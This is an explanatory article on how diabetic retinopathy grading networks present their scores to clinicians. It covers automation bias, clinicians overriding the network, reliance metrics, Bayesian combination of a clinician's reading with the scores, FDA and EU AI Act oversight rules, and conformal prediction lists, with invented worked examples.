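# Showing clinicians a network's score for every severity grade: expert override and automation bias in diagnosis

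## How a grading network produces scores, and what the clinician sees

Severity grading places a disease on an ordered scale, from absent to advanced, to guide the patient's care. Pathologists grade tumours, radiologists grade arthritic joints, and ophthalmologists grade the retinas of people with diabetes. A neural network trained to do this computes a score for every grade, but many displays show the doctor only the grade with the highest score. Researchers in computer-assisted diagnosis disagree about whether doctors would do better if they saw all the scores, especially when the network gets the grade wrong. Diabetic eye disease is a good place to start because its scale is short and one boundary between grades matters more than the others.

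### The five grades of diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), it is the most common cause of new blindness among adults aged 20 to 74 in high-income countries. People can have sight-threatening disease without symptoms, so clinics photograph the retinas of patients who see well. The earliest visible sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a capillary wall. Bleeding and loss of blood supply follow, and in the last stage the retina responds to that loss by growing new vessels.

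The standard research scale for this progression has 14 levels. To use it, a grader rates 21 lesions in every photographic field and enters the ratings into a computer program, which is impractical in a busy clinic. In 2002, 14 people from 11 countries met in Sydney and reduced the levels to five (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022, *Classification of diabetic retinopathy*). Their International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy severity scale is now by far the most common in clinical use. The signs below follow Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*.

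| Grade | What the retina shows | Research levels covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No retinopathy | 10 |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | 20 |
| Moderate | Also small haemorrhages, fatty deposits or pale "cotton wool" spots, but no sign of the severe grade | 35, 43, 47 |
| Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in all four quadrants, beaded veins in two, or prominent abnormal capillaries in one | 53 |
| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | 60 to 85 |

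The most important boundary is between mild and moderate disease. The American Diabetes Association recommends that doctors promptly refer anyone with moderate or worse disease to an ophthalmologist, while patients with none or mild generally return for another examination in a year. (Macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, has its own scale and referral rule.) Screening studies use the same boundary. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, from Liberia, counts moderate, severe and proliferative disease as "referable" and mild disease as not. A one-grade error between none and mild therefore changes little, but grading moderate disease as mild can keep a patient from seeing a specialist.

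In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade the same photographs separately, then discuss their differences until they agreed. The specialists frequently disagreed about whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. In an otherwise clean retina, that distinction alone determines whether the grade is mild or moderate. Working alone, the specialists caught only 74% to 82% of the images that they later agreed were moderate or worse. Researchers call such an agreed grade the reference standard, and studies count a clinician's or network's grade as right when it matches that standard.

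### From image to top label

Krause and colleagues' network takes a retinal photograph of 779 by 779 pixels and processes it through many stages of arithmetic that use millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program gradually adjusted those numbers to bring the network's outputs closer to the known grades of more than 1.6 million images. For a new image, the network gives a number between 0 and 1 for each grade.

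In a standard classifier those numbers come from a function called softmax. The last stage of the network produces one raw output per grade, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw output and divides each result by the total. If z₁ to z₅ are the raw outputs for the five grades, the score for grade k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}+e^{z_4}+e^{z_5}}$$

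Here is an invented case.

| Grade | Raw output | e to that power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| Mild | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.36 |
| Moderate | 2.3 | 9.97 | 0.48 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.08 |
| Proliferative | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 20.60 | 1.00 |

The top label is the grade with the highest score, here "moderate". Its score is less than half of the total, and the two grades that call for no referral together make up 0.42 of the total.

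The scores depend only on the gaps between the raw outputs, so adding 10 to all five leaves the scores unchanged. The formula also doesn't account for the order of the grades, so it places mild no closer to moderate than to proliferative. If the scores cluster around adjacent grades, the network learned that pattern from its training images. The scores sum to one for any input, even an unrelated photograph, so the sum doesn't show that a score of 0.48 means a 48% chance. That depends on calibration, which is how closely the scores match actual frequencies.

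The grade on the screen need not be the one with the highest score, either. Krause and colleagues applied a series of thresholds, starting with the most severe grade. If the proliferative score exceeded a set value, the image was graded proliferative, even if another grade scored higher. If not, they applied a second threshold to the severe score, and so on down the scale. With thresholds of 0.05 for proliferative and 0.07 for severe, for example, the image in the table would be graded severe on a severe score of 0.08. They chose the thresholds to miss as little disease as possible, which led to overgrading. Of the 257 images on which the network and the specialists' consensus disagreed, the network was two or more grades too high on 53 and two or more too low on only 3. A clinician who saw the scores beside such a grade might well wonder why the grade shown was not the one with the highest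 score.

### What appears on the screen

The simplest display shows only the top label. For the example image, the clinician sees "moderate", just as they would for an image that the network scored 0.99 for moderate.

A second design adds a confidence score to the grade, as in "moderate, 0.48". Machine-learning papers often present results this way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which covers both everyday photographs and retinas, prints the top class's label and softmax score beside its example photographs. The clinician can see that confidence in "moderate" is low, but can't tell whether the remaining 0.52 went to mild or to severe.

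A bar chart can show clinicians the network's score for every grade. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) gave ophthalmologists a chart with one bar for each of the five grades. *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, in the trade publication Chief Healthcare Executive, described the bars as showing strength of evidence, which is a looser reading than probability and perhaps a safer one.

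Other systems give a yes or no instead of grades. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, looks for "more than mild" retinopathy, meaning moderate or worse. Its positive result reads "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018), and a negative result means the clinic should screen again in 12 months. In a trial with more than 900 adults, it flagged 87.3% of those with the disease and cleared 89.5% of those without. The American Diabetes Association now lists three such FDA-approved systems. A developer could get a similar answer from grade scores by adding those for moderate and above. For the example image, the sum is 0.58, which gives a "yes" at any cut-off below 0.58.

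The yes/no display suits IDx's aim of letting providers screen patients without an eye specialist to read the images. In that setting, there is often no expert opinion that could conflict with the output. Grade displays are for people who can read the image themselves and may disagree with the network.

### Overriding and over-trusting

In a grading task, a clinician overrides the network by recording a grade other than its top label. An override can correct the network's error or, if the label was right, introduce a new one.

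The opposite and better-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), divides the resulting errors into two types. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the network grades a retina "none", and the reader moves on without noticing the new vessels near the edge of the photograph. In an error of commission, the person adopts a wrong output, as when a reader who would have said "mild" records "severe" because that was the grade on the screen.

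Anchoring is a related but subtler effect, in which people give too much weight to the first information they see. A clinician can reject the network's grade and still choose one closer to it than the image warrants. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's output as one facet of automation bias. A clinician who grades the image before seeing any output has at least had the chance to form an independent view.

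The goal is appropriate reliance, commonly defined as agreeing with the model when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) repeats this definition but warns that the literature has not settled on one. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter test for the pair as a whole, requiring the person with the model to outperform both the person alone and the model alone. The common definition is the useful one for override decisions because it applies to each case, and the clinician faces one image at a time.

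### Measuring reliance

In most experiments on reliance, participants judge a case, see the advice, and then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a staged procedure like this. Twenty of the 22 relied on lay people or crowd workers, so much of what the field knows about reliance is not about experts.

The most direct measure of automation bias is how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate in view. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. Experts abandoned a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice in about 7% of all assisted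 readings, a total that includes the many in which the advice was right or the expert had been wrong at first. If, for example, a correct first judgement met wrong advice in 20 of every 100 readings and the expert gave way in 7, the rate would be 35% of the readings in which the bias could occur. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people do not always give the same estimate for the same image two weeks later.

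For answers on a continuous scale, researchers use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person travels:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the model's 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, which gives a weight of advice of 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means complete adoption. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, and a study of general practitioners judging cancer risk in which the mean weight was 0.54. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It is crude on a five-grade scale because a reader who says "mild"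 and sees "moderate" has no grade in between to move to.

A weight of advice of 0.5 may be wise or foolish, depending on whether the advice was any good. If the true figure in the example was 20%, going halfway was enough to carry the pathologist over the 25% line and into error. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point: measures of how far people follow advice are descriptive, and judging whether they were right to follow it means looking at good and bad advice separately. Schemmer and colleagues do so with a pair of rates:

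- The rate of rightly switching takes the cases where the first judgement was wrong and the advice right, and gives the share in which the person ended up correct.
- The rate of rightly resisting takes the cases where the first judgement was right and the advice wrong, and gives the share in which the person stayed correct. In the invented example above it is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

Both rates exclude cases where the person and the model agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes, agreement is not a clear sign of reliance. On a five-grade scale, the reader and the network can also disagree and both be wrong, as when the reader says "mild", the network says "severe", and the truth is "moderate". Neither rate measures whether the reader then finds the right answer.

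The two rates have to be read together, because a person who ignores all advice scores 100% on resisting wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues tested the rates on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. When the advice came without explanations, participants kept a right answer against wrong advice in 72% of cases, and switched from a wrong answer to follow right advice in 30%. Since the task had only two answers, they gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. They were reluctant to change their minds and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, though the paper takes the 72% as evidence that they could spot wrong advice.

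Recent research still finds that people often fail to override bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A display that makes clinicians more willing to override the network will tend to raise the rate of resisting and lower the rate of switching, and one that makes the network more persuasive will tend to do the reverse. To improve both rates, a display has to help clinicians decide whether to override the network in the case on the screen. Researchers disagree about which display does this best. Some would show every score, while others would narrow the output to a short list of plausible grades, hide it when it is likely to be wrong, or point to the evidence in the image.

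## The argument for showing every grade's score

Supporters of showing every grade's score argue that the top label alone leaves out information the clinician needs in order to act. They add that the clinician has evidence the network lacks, and that nobody can combine that evidence with the network's output without seeing how the network divided its scores among the grades. A reader may accept that the label leaves out needed information and still doubt that clinicians can combine the two sources, so it helps to work through the steps with numbers.

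### Two images with the same label

Here are the scores for two invented retinal photographs.

| Grade | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Moderate | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Severe | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Proliferative | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Moderate or worse | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The whole argument assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 40 of every 100 images scored like A show moderate disease or worse.

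A display that shows only the top label reads "none" for both images, and adding the confidence score makes both read "none, 0.50". With that score, the chance of referable disease (moderate or worse) could be anything from 0 to 0.50, because the remaining 0.50 could belong entirely to mild or entirely to the grades above it. The range is wider with the label alone. "None" can be the top label with a score just over 0.25 while moderate, severe and proliferative each score just under 0.25, which puts the chance of referable disease near 0.75. A decent network would rarely produce such scores, but a clinician who sees only the label can't rule them out.

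Whether the difference matters depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Say that a missed referral is ten times as bad as a needless one, and let p be the chance of moderate disease or worse. Sending the patient home then has an expected cost of 10p, and referring has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referral is the better choice when

$$10p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 0.09$$

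For image A, the expected loss is 4.0 if the clinician sends the patient home and 0.6 if the clinician refers the patient. For image B, the corresponding losses are 0.5 and 0.95. The clinician should therefore refer only the patient in image A.

The factor of ten is debatable, but the conclusion holds for most other choices. If a missed referral is r times as bad as a needless one, the referral threshold is 1/(1 + r). The patient in image A should then see a specialist whenever r is above 1.5, and the patient in image B only when r is above 19. For any r between those values, only the patient in image A should be referred, even though both images carry the same label.

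The same arithmetic shows when the lower scores are irrelevant to referral. If "none" scores above 0.91, the chance of referable disease is below the threshold however the network divided the rest. If the top label is moderate or worse, its score is at least 0.20, because it is the highest of five numbers that sum to one, and 0.20 is already over the threshold. So at a ratio of ten, the other scores can change the network's implied referral only when the top label is "none" or "mild" and those two grades together score less than 0.91. These may be a small share of the images in a screening programme where most eyes are healthy, but they are the ones in which a reassuring label can lead to a missed referral. When the top label already implies referral, the lower scores can still affect urgency. A patient whose image is labelled "moderate" deserves an earlier appointment if proliferative disease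 scores 0.30 than if mild does.

The software could instead add up the scores itself and print "refer" for image A and "do not refer" for image B. Krause and colleagues' thresholds worked similarly, as does a yes/no system like IDx-DR. If the scores were the only evidence and the consequences of a wrong decision were the same for every patient, a printed recommendation would be the better display because it would save a busy clinician some arithmetic.

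But the harm from a wrong decision varies by patient. A wrong "all clear" is worse for a patient who has missed the last three appointments, because they may not come back in a year. If a missed case is 25 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the threshold drops to 1/26, or about 0.04, and the patient in image B should be referred too. A clinician who sees the score of 0.05 can make that adjustment, but one who sees only "do not refer" can't tell how close the call was. The larger problem with the reply is that the scores are rarely the only evidence.

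### What the clinician knows that the network does not

A typical grading network receives only a photograph. The clinician may also have last year's photographs and the patient's blood sugar record, and may know that the patient has complained of blurred vision or that the camera lens was smudged that morning. They can also dilate the pupil and look again.

Even when the clinician has only the photograph, a second reader helps if that reader makes mistakes on different images. When the specialists in Krause and colleagues' study discussed their differences, each could explain how sure they were and what else they had considered. A network that outputs only one grade gives the clinician much less information. A clinician who disagrees with that grade has to choose between it and their own without knowing how much higher the network scored it than the other grades.

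### Combining a reading with the scores

Suppose that a clinician looks at both photographs before seeing any output and reads each one as "moderate". How much that reading should change anyone's estimate of the true grade depends on how often this clinician reads "moderate" at each true grade. Suppose the clinician does so for 5% of clean retinas, 20% of mild ones, 60% of moderate ones, 30% of severe ones and 10% of proliferative ones. These percentages need not sum to 100, because each describes a different group of patients. The 20% for mild is meant to reflect the difficulty that Krause and colleagues' specialists had in telling microaneurysms from small haemorrhages.

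Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies each grade's score by the chance of the reading under that grade and divides by the total. If p_k is the network's score for grade k and L_k is the chance of the clinician's reading when k is the true grade, then

$$P(k \mid \text{scores, reading}) = \frac{p_k L_k}{p_1 L_1 + p_2 L_2 + p_3 L_3 + p_4 L_4 + p_5 L_5}$$

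| True grade | Chance of reading "moderate" | A: product | A: combined | B: product | B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| Mild | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.07 | 0.090 | 0.66 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.78 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| Severe | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Proliferative | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.268 | 1 (rounded) | 0.137 | 1 |

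For image A, "moderate" rises from 0.35 to about 0.78, which gives the clinician good reason to override the label. For image B, "moderate" rises from 0.03 to only 0.13, and the most likely grade is now "mild", which neither the network nor the clinician chose.

The difference arises because a reading of "moderate" is stronger evidence against a clean retina than against a mild one. This clinician is 12 times as likely to read "moderate" on a moderate retina as on a clean one (0.60 against 0.05), but only 3 times as likely as on a mild one. In image B the network scored mild 15 times as high as moderate, so the clinician's reading isn't enough to put moderate ahead. In image A the network had already scored moderate above mild.

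The probabilities of the grades from moderate upwards add up to 0.83 for image A and 0.16 for image B, both now above the referral threshold of 1/11. Given the clinician's reading, the patient in image B should therefore see a specialist after all, even though the most probable grade is "mild". A clinician who recorded "mild" and then applied the usual rule for mild disease would send home a patient with roughly a one-in-six chance of needing the referral.

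A clinician who sees only "none, 0.50" may know that images like A and images like B produce that display equally often. If the clinician's own reading of the image is "moderate", they should put the chance of moderate disease at 0.56 for either image and record "moderate" every time, which would be right in 56% of such cases. A clinician who sees all the scores could record "moderate" for images like A and "mild" for images like B, which would be right in 74%. Both clinicians would refer every patient, so here the extra scores improve the recorded grade without changing who is referred.

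Showing every grade's score can improve referral decisions even when the clinician's reading and the network's label seem compatible. Suppose the network labels images A and B "none" and the clinician reads both as "mild". Suppose also that the clinician's chance of reading an image as "mild" is 0.15, 0.55, 0.25, 0.05 or 0.01 when the true grade is none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, respectively. Both "none" and "mild" call for another examination in a year, so nothing prompts a second look. Yet combining the clinician's reading with the network's scores gives a 0.41 chance of moderate disease or worse for image A, compared with 0.02 for image B. In this invented case, the full display would reveal the risk in image A, which comparing the two grades would miss.

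Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) built and tested this kind of combination in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, though on easier material, two collections of everyday photographs. Their method combines the category a person chose with a model's adjusted probabilities for all the categories. The confusion matrix is a full table of the chances used above, with one row for each true category and one column for each answer the person might give. The combination was consistently more accurate than the person or the model alone, and as few as ten labelled examples were enough to estimate the values the method needed. The photographs' categories have no severity order, and misclassifying one doesn't lead to a missed referral, so the result supports the principle more than it supports any particular clinical display.

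A computer did the multiplying in that work, whereas the argument for showing scores to clinicians assumes that a person glancing at five bars will reach nearly the same answer. This assumption is probably the argument's weakest point. Experiments with radiologists have found systematic errors in how they combine a model's probability with their own judgement, and Sayres and colleagues' experiment tested the question directly with ophthalmologists grading retinopathy. Someone who trusts the formula but not the person could instead conclude from the same example that the clinician should grade first, and that the software should then combine that grade with the scores and show the result.

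### Two readings of one photograph

The calculation assumed that the clinician and the network err independently for any given true grade. Among truly clean retinas, for instance, the clinician must be no more likely to read "moderate" on those the network scored high for moderate than on the rest. Multiplying by 0.05 regardless of the network's scores is valid only under this assumption.

Two readings of one image can easily break this assumption. A speck of dust on the lens can look like a haemorrhage to a clinician and also raise the network's score for the moderate grade. Blur can hide the same lesion from both. The network also learned from clinicians' grades, so it may have picked up their habits as well as their skill.

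Suppose images scored like A often contain such a speck, and on those images the clinician reads "moderate" for 30% of clean retinas rather than 5%, and for 40% of mild ones rather than 20%. If the other chances stay the same, the combined chance of moderate disease falls from 0.78 to 0.51. The original calculation in effect counted the speck twice, once in the network's score and again in the clinician's reading.

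The problem is worse if the clinician has seen the output first, because the reading may partly reflect the scores. If the clinician simply follows the network, the reading adds nothing, and the chance of moderate disease in image A should stay at 0.35. This is a reason to have clinicians commit to a grade before the scores appear, whichever display a clinic prefers. Evidence from outside the photograph is also safer to combine with the scores, since a smudge on the lens can't affect last year's image or the patient's account of their symptoms.

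Combining a person's judgment with a model's can still help when the two are partly dependent. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues worked out when the combination can beat either alone. This is possible even when one is more accurate than the other, provided the gap in accuracy stays within a limit that depends on how closely the person's confidence and the model's are correlated. A clinic would need to know that correlation for its own readers and network, which the example can't provide.

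### A ground for the override

The scores also give the clinician something definite to check, whereas a clinician who sees only "none" has to search for every possible sign of disease. In image A the network's second-highest score, after "none", is for "moderate", so the clinician can look for small haemorrhages, fatty deposits or cotton wool spots anywhere in the retina. In image B the second-highest score is for "mild", so the clinician can look for a microaneurysm.

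After the check, the clinician can write down why they departed from the label. For image A, the note might read: "Small haemorrhage below the macula. Network scored moderate at 0.35, second-highest after 'none'. Recorded moderate." A colleague who reviews the case can then check the image for the haemorrhage. For image B, a clinician who wants to record "moderate" can see that the network scored that grade at 0.03, which is a good reason to look again before signing.

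A low score should make a clinician more cautious about overriding the network, but it shouldn't rule out an override. Suppose the clinician sees new vessels in image B, whose proliferative score is 0.01. If the clinician reports new vessels in 90% of proliferative retinas and in 0.1% of all others, the chance of proliferative disease rises from 0.01 to 0.90. In the mild case, the score outweighed the clinician's finding because microaneurysms and small haemorrhages are easy to confuse. How far the clinician should defer to the scores depends on how reliable the clinician's own evidence is, which the scores don't measure.

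### The FDA on lists and single outputs

American regulators once made a related argument about automation bias and software that offers doctors recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines. It must also support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them. The FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets each criterion.

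Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a list of diagnostic options would meet the criterion on recommendations, whether or not it was prioritised, but a specific diagnostic output would not, as Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) explained when presenting the guidance for the agency in *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*. Part of the agency's reasoning was that automation bias is more likely when software gives the user a single selected output than when it gives a list, according to the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022). The guidance also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, as two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), recall in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. By analogy, a single grade with its score, such as "none, 0.50", would have counted as a specific output, while a chart of five scored grades looks more like a prioritised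 list.

The preference for lists drew a fair objection from two law firms. Sidley warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most probable. Covington complained that developers seemed obliged to offer a list even where only one option was clinically appropriate. Scores partly answer this objection. A list of five grades without scores presents them as equals, whereas a chart with "none" at 0.99 makes it clear that the other four hardly count. The clinician still has to read every chart, though, and when most retinas are healthy, most charts add little information.

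The FDA has since relaxed its position. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, software that gives a single specific output still fails the criterion on recommendations. However, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate" but gives examples. In one, software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may present one diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". Even if a retinal grader could qualify, images A and B would both fail that test, because the alternatives to "none" make up half the total in each.

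A retinal grader can't qualify for the exemption because it analyses a medical image. Software that does so remains a regulated device, whatever its output. Two of the FDA's examples of devices are close to the displays discussed here. One gives a prioritised list of possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image, and the other highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses the severity of the disease. The first fails two of the four criteria for exemption and the second fails three, but failing one is enough to rule it out. Fulmer and Paulsen had given the same rule for images in 2022. A manufacturer therefore gains no exemption by showing five bars. The guidance is useful here as a record of how a regulator thought about options and bias, but it gives no direct instruction for image-grading displays.

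The FDA's revised guidance moved its discussion of automation bias from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review. Law firms describe the change differently. Gonzalez and Newberger report the move, as does Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the agency removed the discussion. Under independent review, the guidance still defines automation bias and its two types of error, and adds that the bias grows when there is too little time to consider other information. Two agency officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), repeated the passage in March in a public presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

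The agency did drop the claim most relevant to displays, that a single output makes automation bias more likely. It cited no evidence against that claim, and it had little evidence on the bias in general. Cooley points out that the only support the agency cites for its concern is a 2004 aeronautics paper. The history of the guidance therefore provides a plausible argument for the full display but almost no data.

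In the new text, the FDA also recommends that software give clinicians relevant information about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or unexpected input data, so that they can apply their own judgement. But it advises against overloading them, and recommends putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available as appropriate. A retinal grader could follow both recommendations by first showing the combined score for moderate or worse, 0.40 for image A and 0.05 for image B, and letting the clinician click once to see the five bars.

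### Override in the EU AI Act

European law approaches the problem through the person who supervises the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the official text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to do several things that bear on an override:

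- remain aware of possible automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output

The article does not mention scores, alternatives or lists. A grader that shows only "none", with a menu for recording another grade, would appear to satisfy the provision on overriding. Supporters of the full display have a stronger argument under the provision on interpretation, since it is hard to see how anyone could correctly interpret "none" for image A without knowing that the network's estimated chance of referable disease was 0.40. But the article lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, leave them for the hospital or clinic to carry out, or do both, so a training course on automation bias might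 count as much as a chart of the scores.

The provision on bias is also modest, since it concerns only awareness, and a clinician can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it at the end of a long list. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer has recognised the bias. Without such a standard, regulators have no agreed way to decide which displays comply.

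Most medical AI will come under these rules, but later than lawmakers first planned. A device containing AI counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess its conformity. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this applies to the great majority of such devices, including diagnostic imaging software. Industry associations lobbied unsuccessfully to have the requirements applied through device law alone. The requirements were, however, postponed by the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. The start moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. The European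 Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives both new dates.

Article 14 may end up applying to retinal graders in a weaker form. The Omnibus agreement lets the Commission limit specific requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Taylor Wessing notes that a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

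## The argument for showing fewer grades, or no prediction

A chart of five scores helps clinicians only if they have time to read it and can weigh what it shows, and critics of the full display doubt both. A clinic that reads 100 photographs in a session would show its clinicians 500 scores, most of them for healthy eyes. Reading a score of 0.01 for severe disease would leave them less time to examine the photograph itself.

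The smallest scores may also be mostly noise. Because softmax is exponential, a modest error in the raw outputs can double a low score. The network scored image B 0.50 for none, 0.45 for mild and 0.05 for the three higher grades together. If the raw outputs for those three grades had each been 0.8 higher, their combined score would be about 0.10. That is above the referral threshold of 1/11, though the top label would still be "none".

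A wrong output can mislead in any format. If a smudge on the lens leads the network to score a healthy retina 0.85 for moderate disease and 0.10 for severe, the label "moderate" and the chart of all five scores both overstate the disease. The chart also looks more precise. Showing no prediction would leave the clinician's own reading unaffected.

Critics therefore propose either a short list of grades or, in doubtful cases, no output at all.

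### Building a short list

Hirsch and Goldberger (2024) argue in *A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set* that ruling diagnoses out matters at least as much in medical imaging as naming the most likely one. A list of possible diagnoses, they argue, leaves the physician with only a few options to investigate.

A developer could build such a list by adding up the scores from the highest down until they reach 0.90, but that works only if the scores are calibrated. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the late 1990s, avoids this assumption by setting the cut-off from cases with known answers. In its simplest form it has four steps:

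1. Collect a calibration set of images that the network did not train on and that experts have already graded, say 99 of them.
2. For each image, compute one minus the score that the network gave the true grade. If the true grade scored 0.80, the value is 0.20. If it scored only 0.10, the value is 0.90.
3. Sort the 99 values from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new image, list every grade for which one minus the score is at most 0.75, which means every grade that scores at least 0.25.

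Taking the 90th value gives the list a 90% chance of including the true grade, provided the new image comes from the same stream of patients as the 99 calibration images. Nobody can compute the new image's own value without knowing its true grade, but that value is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions when all the values are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and the list includes the true grade exactly when it is. For n calibration images and an error rate α, the position to take is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

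This argument doesn't depend on the network being good, because a poor network just produces longer lists. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested conformal prediction on screening for retinal diseases, found that uncorrected lists contained the true answer in fewer than 40% of cases in several comparisons, and almost never in one. Conformal prediction brought the rate close to the target even there.

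With a cut-off of 0.25, the list for image B is "none, mild". The network scored image A 0.50 for none, 0.10 for mild and 0.35 for moderate, so its list is "none, moderate". Both images share the label "none", but the lists show that a grade calling for referral is plausible for A and not for B.

A list can also include the right answer when the top label is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the list contained the true class in 79.7% of the cases that the model misclassified. That figure means little without the length of the lists, since a list of every class would score 100%. *Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) therefore also measures the average length of the lists and how often they contain only the correct grade. Requiring the lists to contain the right answer more often makes them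 longer. When Hirsch and Goldberger sorted images of kidney cells into types, raising that target from 90% to 95% lengthened their average list from 2.2 types to 2.8.

### Closing the gap between grades

The list for image A has two grades and skips mild, which lies between them. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a gap understates the uncertainty, because a list of two distant grades looks no more uncertain than a list of two adjacent ones.

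Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022), in *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, built lists of grades without gaps for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that radiologists grade from none to severe. Their procedure starts with the highest-scoring grade and keeps adding the higher-scoring of the neighbouring grades until the total score reaches a cut-off. The cut-off is the smallest total at which enough of the lists for the calibration set contain the true grade (90 of 99 in the retinal example).

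If the cut-off is 0.90, the list for image A contains "none", "mild" and "moderate", because the scores total 0.50 after the first grade, 0.60 after the second and 0.95 after the third. The list for image B contains only "none" and "mild", which total 0.95.

Building a list outward from the highest-scoring grade can miss disease at the far end of the scale. Haas and colleagues give an example with five ordered grades scored 0.09, 0.12, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.35. On the retinal scale, these would be the scores for none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The procedure starts at moderate, adds mild because it scores higher than severe, and then adds none for the same reason. The resulting three-grade list omits proliferative disease, which has the second-highest score.

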